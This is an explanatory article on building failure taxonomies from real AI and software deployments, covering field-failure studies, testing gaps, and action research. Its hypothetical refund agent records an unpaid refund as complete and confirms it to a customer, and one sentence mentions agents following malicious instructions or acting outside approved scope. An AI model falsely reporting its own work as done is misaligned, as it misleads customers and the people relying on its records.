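# Failure taxonomies built from real-world AI deployments, and what controlled tests miss

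## What is a field failure, and what is a failure taxonomy for?

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways a system goes wrong, with rules for assigning cases to them. Engineers have used failure taxonomies for hardware and software for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to build them for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools, running code or acting on accounts and files. Some of this work draws on laboratory runs, and some on deployment, meaning the use of a system for real work by people who depend on the result. A field failure is a failure that occurs in deployment, after the system has passed whatever tests came before release.

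*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a field failure in a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code) and 827 further checks on how the system was running. A logging bug put the text of an error page into the material that the agent's language model drew on. The model turned it into a confident industry analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every test passed, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

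The digest is an incident, meaning one documented occurrence of failure in deployment. Wu's written account of what caused it and how it was discovered is a postmortem. Investigators often work from a trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent read, wrote and did during one run. In a controlled test, unlike in deployment, the evaluator sets the tasks, the environment and the scoring. A benchmark is a controlled test that keeps the tasks and scoring rule fixed so that people can compare systems.

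Agents can fail in more ways than chatbots. Like a chatbot, an agent can give a wrong answer, but it can also pick the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose private data or take an action outside its approved scope (*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, 2026).

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when users can justifiably trust a computing system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, three words that most people use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or suspected cause of an error.

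Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds through a payment service, and the agent's instructions describe the service as taking amounts in dollars. The payment company then changes the interface to accept only whole cents. The outdated description is now a fault, and it lies dormant until a customer asks for $12.50 back. The agent sends "12.50" and the service rejects the call. The agent repeats the same request a few times, then records the refund in its notes as complete. The malformed amount and the false entry are both errors. The failure occurs when the customer receives a message confirming a refund that nobody has paid.

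If the agent had converted the amount after the first rejection, the customer would have noticed nothing. There would have been a fault and an error but no failure, and Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the user. But who counts as the user depends partly on where the analyst chooses to draw the system's boundary, so two careful people could study the same refund and report different numbers of failures. An engineer who treats the payment connection as its own system will count the rejected call as that system's failure, and the same event is then an external fault for the agent that depends on it. Failures pass from component to component in this way.

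They could also disagree about whether a failure happened. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, so a service can satisfy its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. The researchers accept that failures are therefore sometimes "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. Benchmark designers settle this question in advance when they write the scoring rule, but in deployment somebody has to notice that something is wrong and then decide what it was.

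Whether anyone notices a failure depends on whether something raises an alarm. The 2004 taxonomy separates signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. The platform-crisis digest was unsignalled, since Wu's agent delivered several fluent paragraphs without a warning. Wu uses the term "silent failure" for cases like this, where no usable alarm reaches a human. Avizienis and colleagues use the same term for a system that delivers no output at all.

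"Error" is used just as inconsistently. *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (2010), from the engineering association IEEE, defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of that error in software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts a definition in which an error can be either a human action or a wrong state of the system. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) uses a scheme that builds on the IEEE standard, in which the 2004 sense of "error" roughly corresponds to a fault, and the 2004 sense of "fault" to a defect. The 2004 sense of "error" is more useful for agents, because so much of what goes wrong with them is in their state, such as a stale note in memory or an error message stored where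 data should be.

### What categories add to a list of incidents

Engineers can learn from a plain list of incidents, but categories also give them shared names for what went wrong. In the 1993 edition of its standard, IEEE treated "anomaly" as a synonym for error, fault, failure, incident, glitch, gripe and several other words. The 2009 revision defined the main terms separately because people were using the same word for different things and different words for the same thing. For example, one company may log a badly formed request as a "tool error", while another uses that term for a service outage.

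Once failures are sorted into named classes, they can be counted, and the counts can contradict what experienced engineers believe. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a case from MVS, an IBM operating system. Researchers classified field reports of a certain kind of memory corruption in customers' installations and found that the main trigger was boundary conditions (values at the edge of what a program allows for). Timing problems, which engineers commonly believed were the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4 percent of the cases. This made inspecting the code for boundary conditions a better remedy than the obvious one, testing on a wider variety of hardware, because inspection would find many more of these defects for the same money or less.

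Categories can also help direct a failure to whoever can fix it. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) coded 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, by whether the agent, outside conditions or both were responsible. They then inspected 50 episodes from the largest cluster and found a visible fix in 17. In the ten attributed to outside conditions, developers made every fix outside the agent. In the seven attributed to the agent, developers changed the agent itself in four and changed configuration, a framework or documentation in three. The sample is small, and the researchers call it exploratory. The causes and fixes may also match partly because the records used for coding often included a description of the fix.

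A failure taxonomy can also be used to test whether past failures would recur. Wu turned lessons from past incidents into automatic scans of the entire code base, then reviewed how the system's audit had performed on 15 incidents. The audit would not have fully prevented any of them beforehand. With the guards Wu added afterwards, it would block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87 percent), counting guards that Wu judged at least half effective. In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit had failed because nobody had thought of that kind of problem when writing the checks. One operator graded these results on one system, so the percentages may not carry over to others. Still, one would expect any scheme built from past cases to be good at catching repeats and poor at anticipating new problems.

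### One failed call under four labels

A taxonomy's usefulness depends on what it classifies failures by. The refund call fits at least four kinds of category, and each suggests a different repair.

| Basis of the category | Label for the refund case | Repair it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | False confirmation sent to a customer | Hold every confirmation until a payment record exists |
| Location | Payment connector, while the agent is carrying out the task | Correct the amount format in that connector |
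| Mechanism | An interface changed and the agent's description of it did not | Compare all tool descriptions with the live interfaces every day |
| Responsibility | Shared by the payment company and the agent's developers | Agree on notice of changes, and validate requests on the agent's side |

All four labels are correct. The symptom is the easiest to record because it takes no diagnosis, but it groups together failures with different causes. Li and colleagues give the example of two failed tool calls, one caused by the agent inventing an argument and the other by an outage in the outside service. The two can look the same in a log, but rewriting the agent's instructions might fix only the first.

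Knowing where a failure occurred narrows the search for its cause but doesn't tell an engineer who should fix it. Of the 1,189 GitHub episodes that Li and colleagues could fully classify, 771 occurred in the agent's concrete actions during execution. Of those 771, 61 percent had causes outside the agent and 39 percent had causes within it. Wu's first catalogue also sorted incidents by location, but Wu discarded it after finding the same mechanisms in unrelated jobs, where one scan for a mechanism could protect every job at once. Sorting by mechanism suits anyone who maintains a whole system, but a team that maintains only the payment connector may reasonably prefer to know that a failure is in that connector.

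Classifying failures by mechanism or responsibility requires someone to investigate and then make a judgement. Chillarege and colleagues distrusted such judgements. They argued that an organisation that asks programmers where in the process a defect arose is collecting opinions rather than measurements. They preferred to record what the fix changed, because the programmer has just made the fix and knows the answer. This method is hard to apply to a field failure that nobody has fixed yet.

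Researchers can classify failures on more than one basis. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) classified 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects by fault type (34 categories), symptom (12) and root cause (12). Keeping the schemes separate let them measure which symptoms occur with which root causes. For example, failed authentication requests were strongly associated with fragile code for renewing access tokens. Shah and colleagues note that these associations do not establish causation. The most common root cause, at 28.0 percent, was a mismatch in data formats, which is also what went wrong in the refund example.

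### Older schemes

Work on agents owes much to three earlier efforts. Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Chillarege and colleagues developed at IBM, assigns each defect one of eight types according to what the fix changed, and each type points to a stage of development that needs attention. The scheme also records a trigger, the condition that let the defect surface. Ideally, the mix of triggers in customers' use should resemble the mix in system testing, and a marked difference suggests gaps in the test environment. The 2004 dependability taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose in development or in use and whether someone intended it. It lists 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations as likely. IEEE 1044, the anomaly standard, lists the attributes an organisation should record for each defect and failure, such as severity, operating environment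 and the person who observed it. It also requires the organisation to name the reference against which it judges failure. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020, under a procedure for standards that go ten years without revision. Li and colleagues cite all three as foundations but object that none of them can show at which point in an agent's run a failure arose, or which of the agent's capabilities was at fault.

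### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of AI testing often treat three claims as one: that tests miss some failures, that failures in the field are of different kinds from failures in tests, and that test scores make systems look readier than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, uses a single heading about an "evaluation gap" to cover the findings that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour and that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure mode. Both findings are plausible, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

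One well-documented case is enough to show that tests miss some failures, and the platform-crisis digest is one. It is much harder to say how often tests miss them. Wu collected only incidents in which the automatic indicators had shown no problem, and this selection explains why unit tests caught almost none of them.

Failures that tests miss may be of the same kinds as those they catch. Tests might, for example, let through one in a hundred failures of a familiar kind, which would then appear in the field. To show that field failures differ in kind, researchers have to code failures from tests and the field with the same codebook, the written definitions and boundary rules for assigning cases to categories, and then compare the proportions. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between GitHub and the research literature. Failures of external tools and interfaces made up 26.3 percent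 of the GitHub records and 2.8 percent of those from the literature. They warn that the gap may reflect what each source makes visible rather than how often such failures happen. Research papers are also not equivalent to controlled tests.

Readiness means fitness for a stated use, by stated users, at an acceptable rate and severity of failure, which is close to how Avizienis and colleagues define dependability. To show that a score overstates readiness, researchers have to compare it with the judgments of people who would have to work with the output. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) reports one such comparison, by David Rein. Active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real programming issues. This is direct evidence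 of overstatement for one benchmark and one use, but it leaves open whether a better automatic test could have caught the problems in the rejected changes.

A score that predicts unreliably can be too low as well as too high. It could understate the value of a system whose users routinely check and correct its output. People can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* argues that agent evaluations measure how an agent behaves under test, but don't establish whether there is enough evidence to deploy, monitor and audit it within a defined scope. Widespread use doesn't establish this either. *DEMM-Bench* cites industry figures for production readiness of 57.3, 24 and 11 percent, from three different organisations, and cautions against inferring from a system's deployment that it is mature.

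## Why do some failures escape testing before release?

Developers sometimes miss a failure because they left out an obvious test, but sometimes no realistic amount of testing would have found it. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) used users' bug reports to try to work out how common each situation is in ordinary software.

The reports covered five applications from three ecosystems, or families of related software. Three were plugins for Eclipse, a program for writing code. The other two were OpenOffice, an office suite, and Nuxeo, a system for managing web content. The researchers reviewed 412 reports on the Eclipse plugins from 2015, and 155 on OpenOffice and Nuxeo from about a month in 2016. They considered only bugs that developers had confirmed or resolved, dropped reports that contained nothing but raw crash data, and studied 119 in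 detail.

For each fault, the researchers looked for anything about the triggering conditions that would have made it extremely hard to find in the developers' own test environment. If they found such a factor, they called the fault "field-intrinsic". Otherwise, they attributed its escape to bad testing.

### Five ways to escape

Some failures depend on conditions that don't exist anywhere before release. EclipseLink, a plugin that stores Java objects in a database, silently ignored any class containing a lambda expression, which is a compact way of writing a function. The developers had built the plugin before Java 8 introduced lambda expressions. Gazzola and colleagues call this an irreproducible execution condition. They also include extreme load in this category, as when viewers overwhelmed the CBS streaming app during the 2016 Super Bowl.

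In other cases developers could easily have run the right test but had no reason to think of it. Subversive, which connects Eclipse to a version-control system, failed to retrieve folders whose names ended in a space. The specification didn't mention such names, so this was an unknown application condition. Measuring how much of the code the tests executed would not have revealed the fault, because the fault was missing code.

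Testers may also not know how the software's environment behaves. The EclipseLink plugin sometimes failed under heavy load on JRockit, a program that runs Java code. When JRockit optimised the plugin, it could reorder the operations inside one of the plugin's methods, which then returned an incomplete result. JRockit's documentation did not describe this behaviour, which made it an unknown environment condition.

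Even when developers know all the relevant conditions, there may be too many combinations to try, a problem researchers call combinatorial explosion. Subversive's comparison feature broke when a user compared a file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) whose target had moved. In OpenOffice, changing a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italic made any text inside brackets disappear. Specific inputs, as in the OpenOffice bug, accounted for only 18 percent of the combinatorial cases. The rest depended on the state of the application's environment, such as files and operating systems.

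The "bad testing" category includes all the remaining failures. For example, the Subversive plugin reported a conflict between two identical files that had received the same changes on separate branches of a project. Detecting conflicts is one of the plugin's main functions, so its developers should have tested this case.

The researchers' slides, *Testing In-The-Field* (2017), give the number of faults in each category, under earlier names for some of them.

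| Why the fault escaped | Faults | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion | 60 | 50% |
| Bad testing | 36 | 30% |
| Unknown environment condition | 15 | 13% |
| Unknown application condition | 6 | 5% |
| Irreproducible execution condition | 2 | 2% |

The field-intrinsic faults total 83, or 70 percent. Of these, 78 percent involved something outside the application, most often a file, a database or the operating system. Once that environment was in the wrong state, a few user actions were usually enough to trigger the failure. The researchers could count the actions in 70 cases, and 54 of those took three or fewer.

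The 70 percent is a share of faults that had already escaped testing, so it doesn't mean that testing misses most faults. It also depends on a judgement about how much testing is reasonable. Only two of the 119 faults were strictly impossible to trigger before release. A test for the trailing space or the moved file is easy to write once someone has reported the bug. Most of the 83 therefore escaped because testing for them would have taken too much work or because nobody foresaw them.

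Gazzola and colleagues consider their figure conservative because incomplete bug reports may have hidden some field-intrinsic faults. But the errors they describe would move faults between the field-intrinsic categories or inflate one of them, so it isn't clear that the true share is higher. They also expect other kinds of software to differ, such as embedded systems, whose interactions with the physical world are harder to reproduce.

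### Tests can run the right code in the wrong order

Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests execute. In *Behavioral Execution Comparison*, Wang, Brun and Orso (2017) checked how well coverage reflects real use. They recorded how 83 students used the diagram editor JetUML for course projects and how other software used three popular Java libraries. They then compared these recordings with the developers' tests.

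The tests missed an average of only 6.2 percent of the program statements that ran in the field. But they missed 52.6 percent of the patterns that occurred there in short sequences of operations, such as reading a file, checking its format and then closing it. Adding automatically generated tests raised statement coverage slightly but did not reduce the share of missed patterns.

Most of those untested patterns are presumably harmless, but one JetUML user hit a real defect. Of the measures the researchers applied to JetUML, only the comparison of sequences distinguished that user's session from the tests.

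### Running tests in the field

If the conditions that trigger a fault exist only in deployment, developers can run their tests there. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino, Braione and colleagues) reviews 79 studies of such methods. Online testing runs on the system people are using, which makes it the most realistic option, but a test can interfere with their work. Offline testing uses a separate copy in the same environment, though the copy may still alter shared files unless developers isolate it. Developers can also test in-house with data from the field, which the survey calls ex-vivo testing.

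*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) describes pankti, a tool that records data before and after selected parts of a program execute in production, then turns the recordings into new tests. The tool takes the expected results from what the program did, so these tests are probably better at catching later changes than existing mistakes.

In *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022) measured how many missed faults field tests can find. Ordinary unit tests use examples chosen in advance, whereas the "field-ready" tests the researchers wrote for two Java libraries use whatever data the running program is handling at the time. The field-ready tests executed 64 percent of the faults that the original tests had missed and exposed 33 percent.

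About half the time, a test ran the faulty code without revealing the fault. One likely reason is that a test's author knows the right answer for an example chosen in advance, but not for data from the field. A field test can often check only something general, such as whether the program crashes. This is a serious limitation because 44 of the 83 field-intrinsic failures in the 2017 study were silent, meaning that an ordinary user would not recognise them as failures.

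### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. The comparison could therefore measure how well the algorithm read usable images, but not how often a clinic would produce unusable ones.

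For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using Google's system in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had set a minimum image quality to protect accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed the results, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

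The system rejected dark images, as its designers intended. But the clinics wanted to screen patients quickly, so a rejection was often a failure for them. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease and that the extra appointments were unnecessary. The research team later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images alongside patients' records, and clinics no longer automatically referred everyone whose image had failed (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

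Better testing could have predicted part of this. Evaluators could have kept the poor images in the test set and counted how many the system rejected, and they would have seen the lighting if they had visited a few clinics. Nurses' responses, such as spending time retaking or editing rejected images, would have been harder to predict.

A larger study of deployment in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and had encouraging results. For disease that threatened a patient's sight, the system was 94.7 percent accurate, about as accurate as the retina specialists who checked its work. It detected 91.4 percent of these cases, while the specialists detected 84.8 percent. The referral rate was 31.5 percent, but that figure combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable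 images, so it doesn't show how much of the image problem remained. The screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so this accuracy probably coexisted with the difficulties that Beede and colleagues observed.

### What AI agents add

These causes also apply to AI agents, and agents make several of them worse. Conventional programs usually respond the same way to the same input, so one successful test is good evidence about the next run. But *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) reports that language models' outputs vary considerably between repeated runs, and that early testing with controlled prompts can hide this. If an agent fails at random on one run in 200, a team that tries the task 50 times has a 78 percent chance of seeing no failure.

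The hardware and software that run a model can also make its output inconsistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the hardware, that could corrupt the choice of the next word by Claude, the company's AI model. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

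Agents also depend on outside services, which can change or break after release. *AgentCheck* (2026) notes that three well-known tests of tool-using agents all assume that the tools work. It gives developers a way to check how their own agent handles faulty tools. Across five agent configurations, the main weakness was bad data that arrived without an error message, rather than crashes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested agents under simulated production stress. When a service temporarily limited their requests, agents gave up on tasks instead of trying again. When the format of a tool's data changed, errors spread through later calls.

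Both of these are controlled tests, so developers can apparently rehearse some changes in outside services before release. For example, they can simulate an outage without knowing when a real one will happen. But they can't rehearse the exact change a supplier will make next year, just as EclipseLink's developers couldn't test against a version of Java that didn't exist. Differences between the place where developers test an agent and the place where it runs also cause failures. In the personal-assistant system that Wu followed, the failures that stayed hidden longest occurred at boundaries like this, such as the one between the stored code and the deployed copy.

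Tests can also miss memory problems because they often start with a clean session, while a user may return to an old one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In March 2026, engineers tried to save money for users who resumed a session after more than an hour. The agent was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

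The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Developers could have reproduced each of these conditions in-house but hadn't tried them together, which makes this a case of combinatorial explosion.

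Finally, people can ask an agent for almost anything. Engineers can list the settings of ordinary software and choose which combinations to test, but nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a request. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the lab, but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers wrote the prompts. These were chatbots, but agents receive requests from the same kinds of people.

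### Which of these failures could better testing catch?

Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 had three separate causes, and more testing would have helped with some more than others. One cause was an instruction Anthropic added in April that told the model to keep its text short. The change passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop in performance. This kind of failure is the easiest to catch before release, and Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every such change.

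The bug in idle sessions is harder to guard against. A specific test would have caught it, but countless other combinations might matter just as much. Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version and by improving its automated code review. It also plans to introduce some changes gradually, so that problems can surface before they reach everyone.

The remaining complaint was about Anthropic's decision to reduce how long the model reasons by default. The company's tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits, and it judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. The tests had already measured the drop in intelligence, but more tests of the same kind would not have shown whether users preferred the shorter waits, which is what Anthropic needed to know.

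Some faults can be found only in the live system. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for one Claude model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in traffic distribution raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Testing the model on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the error. Afterward, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

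The faults that testing can catch also change as tools improve. After the idle-session bug, Anthropic reran its automated code review on the changes that had introduced it. With access to the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms such a review would raise. But the result suggests that some of the faults that Gazzola and colleagues considered field-intrinsic in 2017 would be easier to find before release today. Better code review would help least with faults like the Java 8 one, where the code encounters something that didn't exist when it was released. For those faults, developers have to notice the problem quickly and be able to undo or repair the damage.

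## How does action research turn a deployment into a study of failure?

In action research, an investigator works with an organisation to change something, studies the result and repeats the cycle. When the change is a fix for a failure, it also tests whether engineers have understood that failure. If they have identified and removed the cause, the failure should stop.

The psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term "action research" in 1944. His 1946 paper *Action Research and Minority Problems* describes a spiral of steps, each combining planning, action and fact-finding about the action's result. Lawler and Mirvis, in *Rigor and Relevance in Organizational Research*, credit him with the maxim "You cannot understand a system until you try to change it." According to the blog post *Key Journal Article*, Lewin also held that such research need not be less scientific than pure social science.

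Later researchers turned the spiral into a procedure. *An assessment of the scientific merits of action research* (Susman and Evered, 1978) is usually cited for a five-phase cycle of diagnosing, planning, acting, evaluating and specifying learning. *Principles of canonical action research* (Davison, Martinsons and Kock, 2004) includes a similar cycle among its five principles. The other four are an agreement between researcher and client, a role for theory, change through action, and lessons useful for both research and practice.

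### Two cycles with a refund agent

To see what each phase contributes to a failure taxonomy, suppose the shop invites a researcher to study its refund agent. Most refunds go through, but the agent sometimes confirms a refund that nobody has paid.

Before the first cycle, the researcher and the shop sign an agreement. It gives the researcher access to traces and payment records, names the person who can approve changes to the agent, and states when the shop must stop an experiment. It also defines a failure as any confirmation without a matching payment.

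Diagnosing begins with collecting cases. Complaints would reveal only the failures that customers notice, so the researcher compares every confirmation with the payment records and finds 48 false confirmations among 6,000 refund requests over eight weeks. The researcher writes an incident report for each one, recording what the agent did, which versions of the model, instructions and tools it used, and how long the failure went unnoticed. The first ten traces all involve refunds to gift cards. The gift-card service has changed the format in which it accepts amounts, and the agent's description of the service is out of date. The team puts all 48 incidents in a category named "outdated tool description".

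In the planning phase, the team chooses a fix and writes down what should happen if the diagnosis is right. Here, the team will correct the description and compare it with the live service every day. If outdated descriptions caused all 48 incidents, false confirmations should almost disappear. Recording the prediction in advance makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. *The Roles of Theory in Canonical Action Research* (Davison, Martinsons and Ou, 2012) distinguishes a project's focal theory, which explains why a change should work, from instrumental theories, which help people carry out tasks such as diagnosis. The supposed cause of a failure category is a small-scale focal theory.

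The shop then makes this one change and, as far as possible, no others. The researcher keeps logging in the same way and notes anything else that might affect the count, such as a new version of the model or a seasonal sale.

To evaluate the fix, the researcher checks another eight weeks and 6,000 requests, and finds 24 false confirmations. Failures have halved, which might satisfy a busy shop, but the prediction was wrong. The researcher reads all 24 traces and finds the correct tool description in each. In 21 cases, the payment service had returned a pending status for the refund, and the agent had recorded it as paid. The other three have no obvious pattern.

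Finally, the team specifies what it has learned by revising the codebook. An incident now counts as "outdated tool description" only if the trace shows a mismatch between the description and the service. A new category covers pending payments. When the researcher sorts the original 48 reports again, 25 show a mismatch, 20 involve a pending payment and three remain unexplained.

In the second cycle, the shop makes the agent wait for the payment service's final response before recording a refund as paid. The team predicts that this will remove the pending cases and leave the unexplained ones. After eight more weeks and another 6,000 requests, the team counts five false confirmations.

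| Category (invented counts) | Before any fix | After correcting the tool description | After waiting for a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated tool description | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pending payment recorded as paid | 20 | 21 | 2 |
| Unexplained | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 24 | 5 |

### What a fix can show

The original category was wrong because it grouped 48 failures under one cause when there were at least two. The researcher might have discovered this by reading every trace at the start, but people tend to stop looking once they have a plausible explanation. The fix forced the team to look again.

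The counts also help rule out other explanations. After the first fix, the mismatches disappeared, but the pending cases went from 20 to 21. If a better model or a change in customers' behaviour had caused the improvement, both counts would probably have fallen.

If a fix leaves half of a category's cases untouched, the category may be flawed, but the engineers may also have written the fix badly, or it may not have been running. The researcher therefore has to check in the traces that the fix was working when the remaining failures occurred.

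A successful fix can also be uninformative. The shop could have held back every confirmation until a payment appeared in its records, which would have stopped all 48 false confirmations regardless of their cause. The shop should probably do this first because it's better for customers. But the researcher wouldn't learn which mechanism was responsible unless the system recorded each confirmation it held back.

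Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. A failure mode that occurs at random and averages three incidents per period will produce none in about one period in 20, even if nobody fixes anything. One period without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the shop had dealt with its three unexplained cases.

### When the researcher also builds the system

In *Action Design Research*, Sein, Henfridsson and colleagues (2011) adapted the method for projects in which researchers help build the technology. They objected that design researchers usually built a system first and evaluated it later. They argued that an organisation reshapes a system by using it, so building, intervening and evaluating should happen together. A team might give an early version to a few people and then try a more mature one in a wider setting. The team reflects on what it is learning throughout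 the project and eventually states lessons that apply to a whole class of problems.

This suits AI agents, because developers keep changing them after release, but those changes make failures harder to count. A team that rewrites an agent's instructions every week can't compare two eight-week periods as the shop did. It would have to record the agent's version in every incident report, and perhaps replay old incidents on the latest version to see whether it still fails.

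Sein and colleagues illustrate their method with a project at Volvo IT that researchers originally carried out as action research. The example helps explain the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works when a team follows it from the start.

### A software company learns from its defects

In *Learning from Past Mistakes*, Goruslu (2026) used action research to study defects in ordinary software at a large company where Goruslu worked as a consultant. The company builds web systems for government, finance and healthcare. It had several thousand records of past defects and their fixes, but had rarely used them except to close individual bugs.

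Goruslu randomly sampled 374 defects from six systems and classified each by how the system failed (11 types) and by the human error that led to the failure (18 origins). Language models did much of the initial sorting, and people reviewed the results.

The project improved the data early on. The company's bug form had no field for where a defect came from, so the project added a menu for the engineer who fixed the bug to fill in. Engineers said that recording the origin, cause and fix took only a few minutes. Goruslu therefore had first-hand judgements for 253 of the 374 defects, whereas someone working only from the old records would have had to infer them all.

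A failure's origin was more useful than its symptom for deciding what to change. A customer-facing notification panel stopped working because of a single wrong setting, and a search page failed because someone had not installed a database component. The code was sound in both cases, so reviewing it more carefully would not have helped. Coding errors still made up about 68 percent of origins, and errors in server logic and database code were about twice as common as errors in the user interface. The company used these figures to decide where to concentrate its code reviews.

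Some defects had two causes. Incorrect payroll figures, for example, came from both a fault in the database code and a duplicated input. Goruslu points out that a safeguard against only one of the errors might not prevent such a failure. In a study like the refund example, such a failure could persist after a fix correctly removed one cause.

The company then began sending developers private feedback on the errors they made most often. Goruslu compared the three months before the feedback with the three months after it for the 19 developers who had done enough work in both periods. Defects fell from 0.42 to 0.34 per task, and the rate fell for 16 of the 19 developers. The entire decline came from the kinds of error the feedback targeted, which fell from 0.22 to 0.14 per task, while the rate for all other defects stayed at 0.20.

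This looks like the pattern in the refund example, but the evidence is weaker. The feedback targeted each developer's most frequent errors, and an error that is unusually frequent in one period tends to be less frequent in the next. That alone wouldn't explain the lower total, because other errors would tend to become more frequent. But the company was also changing its reviews and other quality checks, and there may have been less time to find defects in the newer code. The study had no control group, and Goruslu describes the result as a tentative association.

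### An agent that looks for side effects of immunotherapy

*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Every morning, the agent reads new clinical notes about patients who have received a certain type of cancer immunotherapy in the past year. It looks for harmful side effects, proposes a severity grade and cites its evidence. A person then checks the result. The agent ran in one health system; the ten institutions mentioned in Walsh's *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents* are the researchers' affiliations.

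The team interviewed 21 people who had helped develop or introduce the agent. It concluded that less than 20 percent of the effort had gone into prompts and model development. The rest went into what the researchers call five "heavy lifts": connecting the data, validating the model, showing economic value, managing changes in the model or data over time, and governance. These percentages appear to be estimates rather than totals from timesheets.

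Gallifant and colleagues introduced the agent in a way that resembles action research, though they don't use the term. They spent about six months preparing a reference set of past notes, which two people labelled independently and a cancer specialist adjudicated. They used the failures of early versions to decide how to divide the task among several agents. Once the system met thresholds the team had set in advance, research coordinators tried it on past records. The agent then ran for three months in "silent mode", in which the team logged and checked its alerts but did not send them to the wider clinical staff. After that, the hospital began introducing it to identify patients for a biobank, a collection of samples for research.

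The agent comfortably met the thresholds in a 12-week test on new notes. Its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 92 percent, and the minimum was 80. Human reviewers disagreed with 2 percent of its labels, and the limit was 10. Precision on past notes had been 95 percent, so the earlier test had predicted precision on new notes fairly well.

Working inside the hospital also exposed problems that had little to do with the model's accuracy. A central system removed the formatting from notes to save storage, which affected how they looked to the people checking them. The team had planned to analyse notes in real time, but decided that a daily check was enough for the biobank because staff had 96 hours to register a patient.

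The agent sometimes attributed a medical problem to immunotherapy when the note didn't mention the treatment. This is a recognisable failure mode, but the field guide doesn't count such cases before and after a fix. The five heavy lifts are kinds of work a deployment requires, so they aren't a failure taxonomy.

Neither study shows action research producing a taxonomy of AI failures. Goruslu used the method to study conventional software, and Gallifant and colleagues studied an AI agent without setting out to classify its failures. Wu's study of 22 incidents comes closer, because Wu catalogued how the personal-assistant system failed while repairing it.

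### Other ways to study failures in use

Researchers can also study field failures without changing the deployment. Public incident reports are easy to collect and cover many systems, so Li and colleagues could label more than a thousand episodes from GitHub. But people report only the failures they notice and are willing to share. Researchers often can't get a missing trace or find out how the developers fixed the problem.

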